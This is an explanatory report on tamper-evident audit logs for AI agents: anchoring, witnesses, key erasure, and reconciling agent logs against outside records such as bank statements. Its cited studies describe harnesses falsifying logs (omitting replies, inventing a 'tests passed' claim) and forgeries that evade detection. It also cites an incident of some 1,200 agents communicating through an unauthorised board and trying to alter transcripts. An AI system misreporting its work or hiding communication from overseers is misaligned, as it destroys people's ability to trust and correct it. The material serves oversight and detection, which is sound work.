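*Agent Flight Recorder* avoids most of the conflict by storing each event's encrypted contents outside the log. The hash chain covers only a short record of each event, with its number, time, tool name and a hash of its contents. Each event has its own key, so the shop can show an auditor three events out of a thousand by handing over three keys.

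The software calculates these keys from a single master secret:

K_t = HKDF(master, t), and k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i).

HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a key, always the same key for the same inputs. K_t is the key for batch t, and k_{t,i} is the key for event i in that batch. The shop doesn't have to store thousands of keys, but anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch.

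Calculating keys this way makes erasure harder. If the shop deletes only the key for refund R-4471, it can still recalculate that key from the batch key. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore requires the operator to destroy the batch key or re-encrypt it. It seems the shop must also destroy the master secret, since the batch key can be recalculated from it. Destroying the batch key also makes the other events in the batch unreadable, so the shop must first re-encrypt them under new keys. Re-encrypting them doesn't affect the hash chain, because the chain covers a hash of the readable contents, not the encrypted version.

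A small operator might do better to encrypt each event with its own independent random key and keep the keys in a separate table. To erase an event, the operator would delete its key and every backup of that key.

### What an auditor can check after the key is gone

Suppose the shop has destroyed every means of decrypting R-4471 and kept everything else. The auditor hashes the short record, follows its Merkle proof up to the root and compares the result with the anchored copy, as before. The comparison still shows that the log contained this event, that the event used the refund tool, that the recorder dated it 3:02, and that nobody has changed the record since the shop anchored it. The neighbouring entries still link up, so the erasure doesn't look like tampering.

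The auditor can't decrypt the contents and check them against their hash, so the log's record of the amount, the recipient, the policy check and any approval is lost. The bank can confirm that $1,800 left the account, but not whether the log gave the same figure. If someone else has an exact copy of the contents, the auditor can hash it and confirm that it is genuine.

Anyone who guesses the contents can confirm the guess in the same way, unless the shop added a long random value before hashing, as with the Merkle tree. The shop has to encrypt that value along with the contents, so that both become unreadable together.

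The short record may also identify the customer. If it includes the reference R-4471, anyone with the payment company's statement can connect it to a person. The reference lets the bookkeeper match the records, but it also makes erasure less complete. One solution is to keep the reference inside the encrypted contents and give the short record an unrelated number.

### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure

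The closest European guidance concerns blockchains, whose records are also hard to delete. It is the *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The final version dates from 7 July. According to *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), a Spanish legal news report from El Derecho, the EDPB advises organisations to keep identifying data in ordinary systems and put only proofs, such as keyed hashes, on the chain. Nobody can test guesses against a keyed hash without the secret key. The right to erasure applies in full whatever the technology.

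This advice supports keeping hashes apart from contents, but it doesn't settle whether encrypted contents without a key are still personal data. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, regrets that the final text doesn't give more guidance on when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) may eventually help, but they are a draft put out for comment. *Agent Flight Recorder* doesn't claim that destroying the key satisfies the GDPR, and notes that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining details can be linked to. Destroying the key is surely better than leaving the data readable, but while the encrypted file remains in locked storage, the shop would be unwise to tell the customer that it has deleted everything.

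Key destruction also gives a dishonest manager a new way to hide the refund. Compliance mode may protect the encrypted log for two years, but whoever holds the keys can destroy them to make the log unreadable, then claim that a customer asked for the erasure. The shop should therefore require two people, one from outside the business, to approve each destruction, and log who approved it and which request prompted it. It could also encrypt the customer's name and message under one key and the amount, policy check and approval under another. Then it could destroy the first key to erase the customer's details and still show that the agent paid out $1,800.

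## Depositing fingerprints with an outside party

In the shop's chain of four refunds, the manager could change an entry and recalculate the later hashes, and the log would still pass every check. As *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) explains, even a signed hash chain reveals tampering only when somebody compares it with a trusted copy of its latest hash. The shop therefore has to deposit a copy of that hash with somebody it doesn't control.

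An outside copy also helps against equivocation, which means showing different versions of one log to different people. Suppose the shop keeps two logs that are identical until Monday at noon and then diverge. It shows a $1,800 refund to the customer's lawyer and a $180 refund to a tax inspector. Both chains are valid, and the lawyer and the inspector may never compare their copies. If both check their copies against the shop's latest hash in the same public place, one of the copies will fail to match.

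### Batching, lodging and checking

Sending every entry's hash to an outside party would be slow and sometimes expensive, so operators usually anchor entries in batches. The procedure in *Agent Flight Recorder* would work like this for the shop:

1. The harness hashes each entry and adds it to the hash chain as soon as it writes it.
2. At the end of each batch, the software builds a Merkle tree over the entries and computes its root, M_t.
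3. It links that root to the previous batch by computing R_t = H(M_t, R_{t−1}).
4. It lodges R_t, which is 32 bytes long, with the outside party.
5. It stores each entry with its Merkle proof and a reference to the anchor.
6. Months later, an auditor hashes the entry, follows the proof up to M_t, combines M_t with R_{t−1} and compares the result with the lodged R_t. The auditor also checks that each anchor follows from the one before.

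If the manager deletes all of batch 41, the check in step 6 exposes the gap, because the software computed R_42 from R_41. The recorder's checking program returns "verified", "tampered" or "incomplete". The separate "incomplete" result is useful because a missing proof doesn't show that anybody altered the entry.

Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a proposal submitted to the IETF, advises against skipping step 1 and assembling the log at the end of the day, because this lets the operator choose which records to include, and no later check can detect the choice.

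### Four kinds of anchor

The simplest anchor is a signed digest, which is a short file of hashes. Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records activity in a customer's cloud account, produces one every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each file contains the hashes of the last hour's logs and the signature of the previous digest. This works well unless Amazon is a party to the dispute. An organization that signs its own digests has to send each one to an outside party promptly, because it could otherwise sign a replacement set later.

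A time-stamping authority gives the shop's hash a reliable date, but it would have no reason to notice if the shop got tokens for two versions of its log.

A public transparency log is an append-only Merkle tree that anyone can read, so everyone who looks up the shop's hashes should find the same ones in the same order. The open-source project Sigsum designs its logs to be open to everyone. They store very little about each submission and use the domain name system to limit spam.

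With a public blockchain, the shop writes its hash into the shared ledger. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this through a contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract is about 30 lines long and stores the root, a hash of the previous root, the account that sent them, the batch number and the block's time.

| Anchor | Whom one must trust | Who can check | What the parties must agree on | Cost | If the shop closes |
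|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | Anyone with the public key | Whose key counts | Almost nothing | Survives if somebody else has a copy |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority | Anyone who accepts its certificate | Which authority | Low | Survives if somebody else has the token |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Anyone with the entry and proof | Which log and witnesses | Low | Survives if the log stays online or others copy it |
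| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Anyone with the entry and proof | Which account and contract are the shop's | About a cent on Ethereum in late November 2026 | The hash survives, but not the log |

*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a blockchain when the parties have not agreed on an intermediary. For example, two companies whose agents dealt with each other only once may have no authority or log that both accept. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) adds that a transparency log's operator could delay or omit entries, whereas a blockchain spreads control across many independent validators.

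A blockchain has a smaller advantage over a time-stamping authority than *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests. The paper describes a blockchain as needing no prior agreement on where to deposit hashes, but a verifier must still know which contract and account belong to the shop. The design has operators publish these separately, for example in a signed statement. The parties can also agree to accept a time-stamping authority after the dispute begins, provided that the shop was already using it. Neither method can record a hash that the shop never sends.

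If the parties already trust the same intermediary, a cheaper anchor is usually better. The shop's contract with the payment company could name a time-stamping authority, or the shop could email each day's hash to an accountant they both trust. Neither party would then have to keep a cryptocurrency account funded and its key secure. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that a transparency log or time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler here, and *Who Audits the Auditor?* makes a similar concession for lower-threat settings.

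Paying a company to do the anchoring can also bring back an intermediary the operator meant to avoid. *snaproot* (2026) gives the example of OriginStamp, whose creators present it as decentralised. OriginStamp collects customers' hashes on a central system before putting their combined root on Bitcoin, so customers depend on whoever runs that system.

### Witnesses and split views

The operator of a transparency log can equivocate too, by showing the lawyer one tree and the inspector another. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out that readers can't detect this unless someone other than the log's server tells them what other readers saw. Readers could compare roots with each other, a practice called gossip, but this is hard to organise. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using people's existing contacts in a messaging app. *Think Global, Act Local* instead adds witnesses, outside parties that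 remember the last root they accepted and sign a new one only if it extends the old one.

Even an honest log operator benefits from witnesses. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warns that someone who steals the log's signing key could show false logs to chosen victims without the operator knowing.

If a log has N witnesses and readers accept a root only when at least k of them have signed it, two conflicting roots need at least 2k signatures in total. At least 2k − N witnesses must then have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 11, at least seven would have to cheat, and the log could still run with four offline. The 2015 paper gives an example with more than 3,000 witnesses, in which groups of up to 1,000 could not equivocate. This matches the formula's result for 3,001 witnesses and a threshold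 of 2,001.

This calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians are running 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for this job. But one team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so all 15 depend on its reputation. transparency.dev describes the project's production witness as still in preparation. Some independent operators also offer witnesses. IPng Networks promises in *Certificate Transparency* to support its testing witness until December 2029. A shop that needs guaranteed service would probably have to negotiate it.

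Witnesses check that a log only grows, not that it contains everything its operator promised to include. In Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, a log answers each submission with a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. A dishonest log can break that promise. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated proof tool to determine when the system identifies the right culprit after an attack. The basic system does so only if the log is honest. Google runs an extension that removes this assumption by having Chrome users who opt in send the promises they receive to a monitor, which checks that the certificates are in the log. Adding gossip alone does not remove the assumption.

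The shop should therefore get an inclusion proof and not just file the log operator's promise. In some newer systems, client software checks the proof itself. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, cites the Go Checksum Database, where Google logs a hash for every software module version it observes.

Public logs suit software modules better than customers' refunds. Mih's design keeps the log private and sends witnesses only checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's current size and root, and its size and root at the previous checkpoint. Suppose the shop splits its log in two after checkpoint 40. Both branches extend checkpoint 40, so an auditor who sees only one finds nothing wrong. But a witness that has accepted checkpoint 41 from one branch will reject checkpoint 41 from the other, because it doesn't extend the last checkpoint the witness accepted. A service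 that only timestamps what it receives would sign both checkpoints.

Mih treats a witness run by the operator as a mere replica. This rules out one option in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, where an organisation keeps the latest hash on several servers that together still work if some are faulty or malicious. If the organisation owns all the servers, they protect the hash from an intruder who controls one of them, but not from the organisation itself.

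### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* measured what each layer of protection adds. Its tests used artificial logs of up to 10,000 agent tool calls, such as file edits, database queries and requests for approval. They compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. The timing tests ran 30 times on a single computer.

The attack tests altered a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two events. A fork is a second version of the log that diverges from the first partway through, as in the equivocation example.

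| Configuration | What it adds | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Swaps caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Schema | Eight structured fields in a fixed binary format | 6.0 microseconds | 476 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain | Hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
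| Merkle | A Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 microseconds | 512 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Full | Blockchain anchors | 47.6 microseconds | 512 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

None of the configurations raised a false alarm. The full system takes a median of about 48 microseconds per event, roughly the same as the chain alone. The median doesn't reflect the delay at the end of each batch, when building the tree takes about 4 milliseconds and preparing a signed blockchain transaction raises the delay to about 30 milliseconds. A live system could send the transaction in the background.

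The chain missed only changes to the last event. The Merkle layer caught those too, because the software had stored the event's hash when it closed the batch. To test forks, the researchers anchored one branch, recorded a second branch separately, and compared it with the first branch's anchors. None of the ten forks matched. Without the anchors, both branches passed every check.

The scores for edits and deletions probably make the unanchored configurations look safer than they are. The simulated attacker seems to have left the later hashes alone, since a chain can't catch someone who recalculates them. A manager with full control of the log could recalculate those hashes and rebuild the Merkle trees, and only the anchored configuration would stop them.

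Some of the evidence is also limited. The researchers ran each attack test only once, on artificial data. They replayed five real runs of a coding agent and found a similar pattern of overhead, but those runs contained just 38 events, with no approvals or delegations. They did not build a version with time-stamp tokens or signed digests, so the tests show that an outside anchor helps, but not that a blockchain is better than these cheaper alternatives. A token for each original root would have exposed the same ten forks, as long as the auditor knew which tokens came first.

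### Cost and the compromise window

The compromise window is the time since the last anchor. Someone can rewrite entries logged in that window, and the next anchor won't reveal the change. Anchoring more often shortens the window but costs more.

Ethereum, the blockchain for which the researchers wrote their contract, measures the work in a transaction in units called gas. The fee is the amount of gas times its price, which users quote in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. The researchers lodged 100 anchors on a test network for Base. Base is a second-layer chain, which processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. The average anchor used 91,800 gas. They assumed a price of 30 gwei on Ethereum and $2,500 per ether:

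91,800 × 30 gwei = 0.002754 ether, or $6.885 per anchor.

At their assumed second-layer price of 0.01 gwei, an anchor costs about $0.0023.

Those Ethereum prices are out of date. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median of 0.062 gwei on 26 November 2026, with ether at about $1,692, so an anchor would cost about one cent. *Building on Ethereum in 2026*, on Ethereum's website, gives an average of about 0.5 gwei for April, or roughly 11 cents per anchor. The table shows the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries, assuming one entry per second.

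| Entries per anchor | Anchors | Compromise window | Ethereum, assumed prices | Second layer, assumed prices | Ethereum, 26 November prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 | $96.30 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 | $19.26 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | $6,885 | $2.30 | $9.63 |
| 500 | 200 | 8 min 20 s | $1,377 | $0.46 | $1.93 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16 min 40 s | $688.50 | $0.23 | $0.96 |

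In the paper's figures, Ethereum is 3,000 times as expensive as the second layer. At November prices, Ethereum would be only about six times as expensive if the second-layer price were still 0.01 gwei. Most operators could then afford to use Ethereum directly.

These costs may soon change again. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports that an upgrade with new gas charges is due to reach a test network on 15 December, so both the amount of gas per anchor and its price may change. An operator can also use less gas by publishing a root in a transaction instead of using the contract. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) estimates that this takes 23,176 gas, about a quarter of what the contract needs.

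A shop should anchor its log at fixed time intervals rather than after a set number of entries. If it makes 300 refunds in a ten-hour day, anchoring in batches of 100 leaves a window of more than three hours. Anchoring every ten minutes, day and night, would cost about $1.40 a day at the November price. The window would be a little longer than ten minutes because the outside party takes time to confirm each anchor.

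In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) suggests setting the anchoring schedule by risk. Routine messages can wait for the next batch, while approvals, policy exceptions and calls to outside tools may need anchoring at once. If the shop had anchored the record of the $1,800 refund immediately, the manager would have had at most a few minutes to rewrite it unnoticed, instead of the two hours until five o'clock.

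### Delays, outages and rival anchors

A manager who knows the schedule can also interrupt it. Suppose the shop anchors every ten minutes, and the manager stops the anchoring software at 3:05, rewrites the refund and restarts the software at 5:00. The 5:00 anchor is valid, and the manager can blame the network for the gap.

Mih's design has the operator declare a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that every witness can detect a missing one. The operator also can't present entries made after the last witnessed checkpoint as stronger evidence than an ordinary log. This settles in advance how much weight those entries deserve, though it doesn't show why the checkpoint was late. Somebody still has to watch for gaps. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that operators could one day put up a deposit that anyone who proves fraud can claim, which would give outsiders a reason to check.

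During a genuine blockchain outage, the agent usually keeps working and the window grows. Many second-layer chains depend on a single server to order transactions, although users can bypass it by submitting theirs through Ethereum. Public logs can also fail without an attack. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired part of a certificate log after a software bug put incorrect data into its Merkle tree. Depositing each root in two places would protect an operator against such a failure.

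An anchor can't replace lost records, and *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* notes that blocking access to the stored batches is enough to stop an investigator from reconstructing events. The shop should keep whole batches so that if it loses only a Merkle proof, it can compute a new one from the other records. The parties also need a separate agreement on who stores the records and who may see them.

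If an auditor finds two anchors for the same batch from the same account, *Agent Flight Recorder* counts the earlier one and treats the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. Mih likewise tells witnesses never to treat an inconsistent checkpoint as an error to retry. But a shop that restores its server from an old backup could produce a conflicting anchor by accident. The shop would be wise to tell its witnesses about the restoration and start a new log that refers to the old one.

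The rule also doesn't help if the shop secretly keeps a second log under another account. Mih concedes that a witnessed log may not be the operator's only one. A contract that names the shop's account and log before any dispute would at least stop the shop from choosing between the two logs later.

Someone who steals a signing key can put any date on a forged record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a system in which the services an agent calls publish signed receipts to a public log. The system uses the time the log accepted a receipt, not the date written inside it, to decide whether the service signed it before or after the key was stolen.

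### What an anchor leaves unproved

Brömme's paper proposes an architecture and reports no tests, but it usefully lists what still needs other evidence after an operator anchors a record. The table applies this list to the shop.

| Left unproved | How it could matter for the refund |
|---|---|
| Truth | The agent or the harness may have written the wrong amount |
| Authentic capture | An intruder could discard the real tool call and anchor a harmless substitute |
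| Completeness | A refund made through another program leaves nothing to anchor |
| Authorship and authority | An entry that names the manager doesn't show that the manager approved the refund |
| Authorised anchoring | Someone without permission may have lodged the hash |
| Order of events | A refund's anchor can reach the blockchain before its approval's anchor if it carries a higher fee |
| Cause | A complaint that comes before a refund in the log may not be the reason for it |
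| Compliance | The log may faithfully record a check against a badly designed rule |

Some of these gaps have partial remedies. A gateway can give events sequence numbers before anchoring them, so their order doesn't depend on the blockchain. People and systems can sign their own records before the software hashes them. Splitting the anchoring key among several holders makes theft harder, although Brömme warns that all the parts may be in the same compromised environment.

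Gaps in what gets recorded are harder to fix. Brömme wrote the paper in response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators also found attempts to forge, edit or delete transcripts. Promptly depositing fingerprints of the transcripts with an outside party would have made them harder to rewrite, but it would not have helped with messages that were never recorded.

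## Finding omissions and fabrications with a second record

Hashes, timestamps and anchors protect only what the software has written, so they can't reveal a refund it never logged or an amount it logged as $180 that should have been $1,800. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no seal on an operator's own entries can show that the log is complete.

Finding omissions and fabrications requires a second writer, which is a party or component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. For refunds, the obvious second writer is the bank. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second writer adds for coding agents. The paper uses "hearsay" to mean a record backed only by the party that wrote it.

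### False logs with valid hash chains

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made the harness falsify the log while the agent ran. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had re-run the tests and all of them had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

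They also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that only the harness wrote the logs in every one. Thirteen kept no protected audit log. The other three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote, and one of these added a checksum. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the sixteenth. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

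Logs can also lose entries when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, an unmodified SWE-agent failed to log tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The logs omitted 37 of the 412 calls the model sent. The model had sent 21 of these alongside other calls, 14 had an argument that the harness doesn't accept, and the other 2 omissions had no clear explanation.

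The harness refused at least 35 of the missing calls, so this is less serious than losing a payment. But an investigator trying to learn what the agent had attempted would find no trace of those calls. SWE-agent was also unusual, producing nearly all of the 33 logs that Dai and colleagues found would mislead a reader, out of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses.

### How well readers spot an altered log

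Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise a false log by reading it closely. They had five harnesses attempt fourteen software repairs twice each, which produced 140 logs. A reader received one log at a time, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code.

With the logs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the software fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none of the three identified it in more than 17%. But all three overstated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude labelled 87% of the passages it quoted as having such support, while a program that traced each passage to its author found that 69% did. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek.

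The researchers then altered one item in each of 115 logs by removing a message, changing one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or adding one. They refined their method until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick out the altered one, so the results apply to fairly careful forgeries. Twenty people also read the logs. Three of them read each copy, and the researchers used the majority's answer.

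The first two columns of figures below show the measured rates. The last two apply those rates to 1,000 logs, assuming that somebody has altered 100 of them.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 49 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 49 | 180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 85 | 376 |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 37 | 86 |

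Gemini caught the most altered logs, but it also flagged many clean ones. Catch rate alone is a poor measure, because a reader that flagged every log would catch every altered one. In this example, fewer than one in five of Gemini's flags would be right, compared with about half of Claude's. If only one log in a hundred were altered, about one in twelve of Claude's flags would be right. Some of Gemini's false alarms occurred because the researchers' software had replaced repeated text with markers that made clean logs look edited.

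Omissions were especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether an aider log was a faithful account, Claude flagged 5 of 13 honest logs as unfaithful and 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply. DeepSeek flagged 11 of 14 honest logs and 8 of 14 with a missing reply. Both did better with the invented paragraph about passing tests, which Claude caught in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11, perhaps because the logs contained no output from those tests. Newer models may read logs more carefully, but removing a message can leave no evidence in the log.

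### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model, and it has to act on its environment by running programs and changing files. Dai and colleagues put their second writer at these two points. Their method works like this:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model records every request and reply.
2. A monitor records every process that the harness starts, every file that changes, and the exit code of each process, a number that shows whether a program finished successfully.
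3. The proxy and monitor write to a ledger that the harness can't alter. The ledger is hash-chained, and an outside service timestamps its latest hash.
4. After the run, a program splits the harness's log into units. A unit is one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
5. The program looks for each ledger unit in the log. A unit that is missing from the log is an omission.
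6. It then looks for each log unit in the ledger. A unit that is missing from the ledger is a fabrication, or a genuine entry that somebody has changed.
7. It sets aside known harmless differences, such as an error message that the harness wrote itself.

Steps 5 and 6 reconcile the two records in both directions, which doesn't require judging whether a message sounds plausible. The whole mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 for each log format, and the proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

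| Test | False or altered logs found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to log falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Logs used to develop the rules, with the originals for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New logs from five harnesses, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New logs from three harnesses, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

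In the second test, 15 of the 17 misses were SWE-agent logs, which the researchers had compared in only one direction. In the third, the single false alarm understates how often the program flags clean logs, because the researchers added some of the exemptions in step 7 after they had read the logs. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. In the last test, the researchers' original script found only 3 of one harness's 8 omissions because it couldn't decode the exported database. The 52 includes all 8, which they found after decoding it.

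The fourth test is therefore the strongest evidence, since the researchers had committed every rule before the logs existed. The program raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3.5%, which would mean about 30 in 900 clean logs. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers compared each of 199 clean logs with the ledger from a different run, and the program flagged all 199.

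### What the ledger missed

In the fourth test, the program missed one omission and one changed entry. The changed entry was the last test result of a run, altered from FAILED to PASSED. The harness never sent that result back to the model, so the proxy had no copy of it. The monitor had recorded the exit code, but the comparison in steps 5 and 6 doesn't use exit codes. Of the six misses among the 115 logs in the third test, one was an omission and five were fabrications. Three of the fabrications were copies of text already in the ledger, and the other two were in parts of the log that the rules didn't cover.

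The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one false item to each of 100 logs without being detected. The program caught all 65 items that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version, in which each ledger item could account for only one log item, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness that the original version had passed.

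This evidence comes from coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. The researchers ran the ledger themselves and assumed its operator was honest. Payments are easier to check in one respect, since a refund has an amount and a reference instead of pages of text, but nobody has measured such detection rates for an ordinary shop.

### A second writer for each kind of action

Zhao suggests that every operator name a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. The best second writer depends on where the action takes effect.

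| Action | Second writer | What its record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Bank | Amount, date and account paid | Whether the agent or a person ordered it |
| Email | Mail gateway | Recipient, time and a hash of each attachment | Who sent it, if several people share the account |
| Tool call | Model provider | The exact text that the model received and wrote | Whether the harness carried out the call |
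| Approval | Authorisation server | Which account approved what, and when | Whether the person understood it |
| Braking | Brake sensor with its own recorder | When the brakes engaged and how hard | Which software gave the command, and why |

A record made close to an action's effect is better than a record of the request. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a test program whose log reported 48 completed runs in one minute. None of them had taken place, according to the event ledger kept by the system under test.

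The action also has to pass through the second writer. If the agent can send email through a personal webmail account, the company's gateway has no record of it, and a perfect match between the gateway's record and the log confirms only the log's entries for company mail. The operator should list every route the agent can use to pay, send or change something, and close the routes that no second writer covers.

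The service that receives an agent's call could also create the second record by issuing the signed receipts that Figuera proposes. The service encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond. But an agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, and a service can collude with the operator. The public log that holds the receipts could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would still verify. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026, so for now most operators will have to rely on records that banks, mail systems and model providers already keep.

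### A week of refunds against the bank statement

Suppose the shop still has its original faulty harness, which logged $180 for refund R-4471, and that a few other things went wrong in the same week. The bookkeeper downloads the statement directly from the bank, because a copy supplied by the manager would be a record that the manager could have edited. The statement lists each refund with the shop's reference. (If the payment company settles a whole day's refunds with the bank as one sum, the bookkeeper checks that sum against the bank and the separate refunds against the payment company's itemised statement.)

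The bookkeeper first matches the entries by reference, using each bank entry only once, then compares the amounts and lists any unmatched entries in either record.

| Reference | System log | Bank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-4468 | $45 | $45 | Match |
| R-4469 | $60 | $60 and $60 | Two payments, one log entry |
| R-4470 | $32 on Monday | $32 on Wednesday | Match after a delay |
| R-4471 | $180 | $1,800 | Different amounts |
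| R-4472 | $25 | $25 | Match |
| R-4473 | $90 | None | Log entry without a payment |
| None | None | $30 | Payment without a log entry |
| Total | $432 | $2,052 | Bank shows $1,620 more |

The total difference of $1,620 equals the error in R-4471, so a bookkeeper who compared only the totals would find that one mistake and stop. The other three errors cancel out, because the extra $60 and the unlogged $30 add up to the $90 that never left the account.

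R-4469 shows why bank payments and log entries should be matched one to one. If the bookkeeper checked only that each bank payment had a log entry with the same reference and amount, both $60 payments would pass. Dai and colleagues' attacker exploited the same weakness. The second $60 payment was probably caused by a retry after a lost reply, and the payment company can confirm whether it received two requests.

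For R-4471, the bank's record establishes how much money moved, but not where the mistake arose. The model provider's copy of the conversation can help locate it. If the tool call in that copy shows 1800, the model made the error, and if it shows 180, the refund tool did. The copy would also contain the closing message from which the harness took the $180.

R-4473 may just be late, so the shop should set a deadline, such as five working days, after which an unmatched entry counts as an error. It should do this before looking at the results. Otherwise it can dismiss any mismatch as a delay, much as exemptions written afterwards cut Dai and colleagues' false alarms from 37 to 1. If the payment company says it declined the refund, the harness probably logged the request as though it had succeeded.

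The agent may have made the $30 payment by an unlogged route, or the manager may have made it on the payment company's website. The payment company can probably identify which login was used, but that won't help if the manager and the agent share one, so the shop should give the agent its own. Zhao's case of the unlogged fourth email has the same problem, and the remedy there is for the gateway to record which client sent each message.

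Once the bookkeeper has explained a mismatch, the shop should add a correcting entry that refers to the original entry and leave the original unchanged. Editing it would break the hash chain and destroy the evidence of what the log first contained.

The shop can also test the procedure by running it against the wrong week's statement. Nearly every entry should fail to match. If many entries match, the matching rules are too loose.

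### When the second record is wrong

When an operator's log and an outside record disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, and it may be the outside record. A bank can post a payment and later reverse it. A mail gateway can record a delivery that the recipient's server then discards, and a brake sensor can fail. Before blaming the log, an investigator should look for a third record, such as the customer's bank statement.

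A second record can also repeat the first record's mistake. Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported failed tests as passed, both in its log and to the model. Tests failed in 11 of its 14 runs. Because the model received the false result, the proxy's copy of the conversation contained it too. In two runs the agent never fixed the software. Claude judged both correctly from the log alone, but wrongly called both fixed when it also had the ledger, presumably because the ledger seemed to confirm the false result. Checking the exit codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness reported results accurately.

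The shop could have the same problem. If its harness sent the model a message reporting a $180 payment, the provider's copy and the log would both contain $180. The bank's record doesn't depend on what the harness sent the model.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested a second record more closely connected to the first, a list kept by the dispatcher, which is the part of the software that runs the tools. The test used 48 runs of two small models on simple accounting tasks. Khatchadourian made two incomplete copies of each run's record, one without the first tool call and one without any tool calls. The repeated runs still agreed perfectly with one another, since every copy lacked the same calls. A check for required tools caught half of the 96 incomplete copies. Checking against the dispatcher's list caught all 96 and flagged none of the 48 complete records.

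That is a good result for a check that takes little effort, and it would catch many ordinary logging bugs. But the dispatcher and the log were parts of the same program, so a call that the program failed to detect could be missing from both.

### When one company keeps both records

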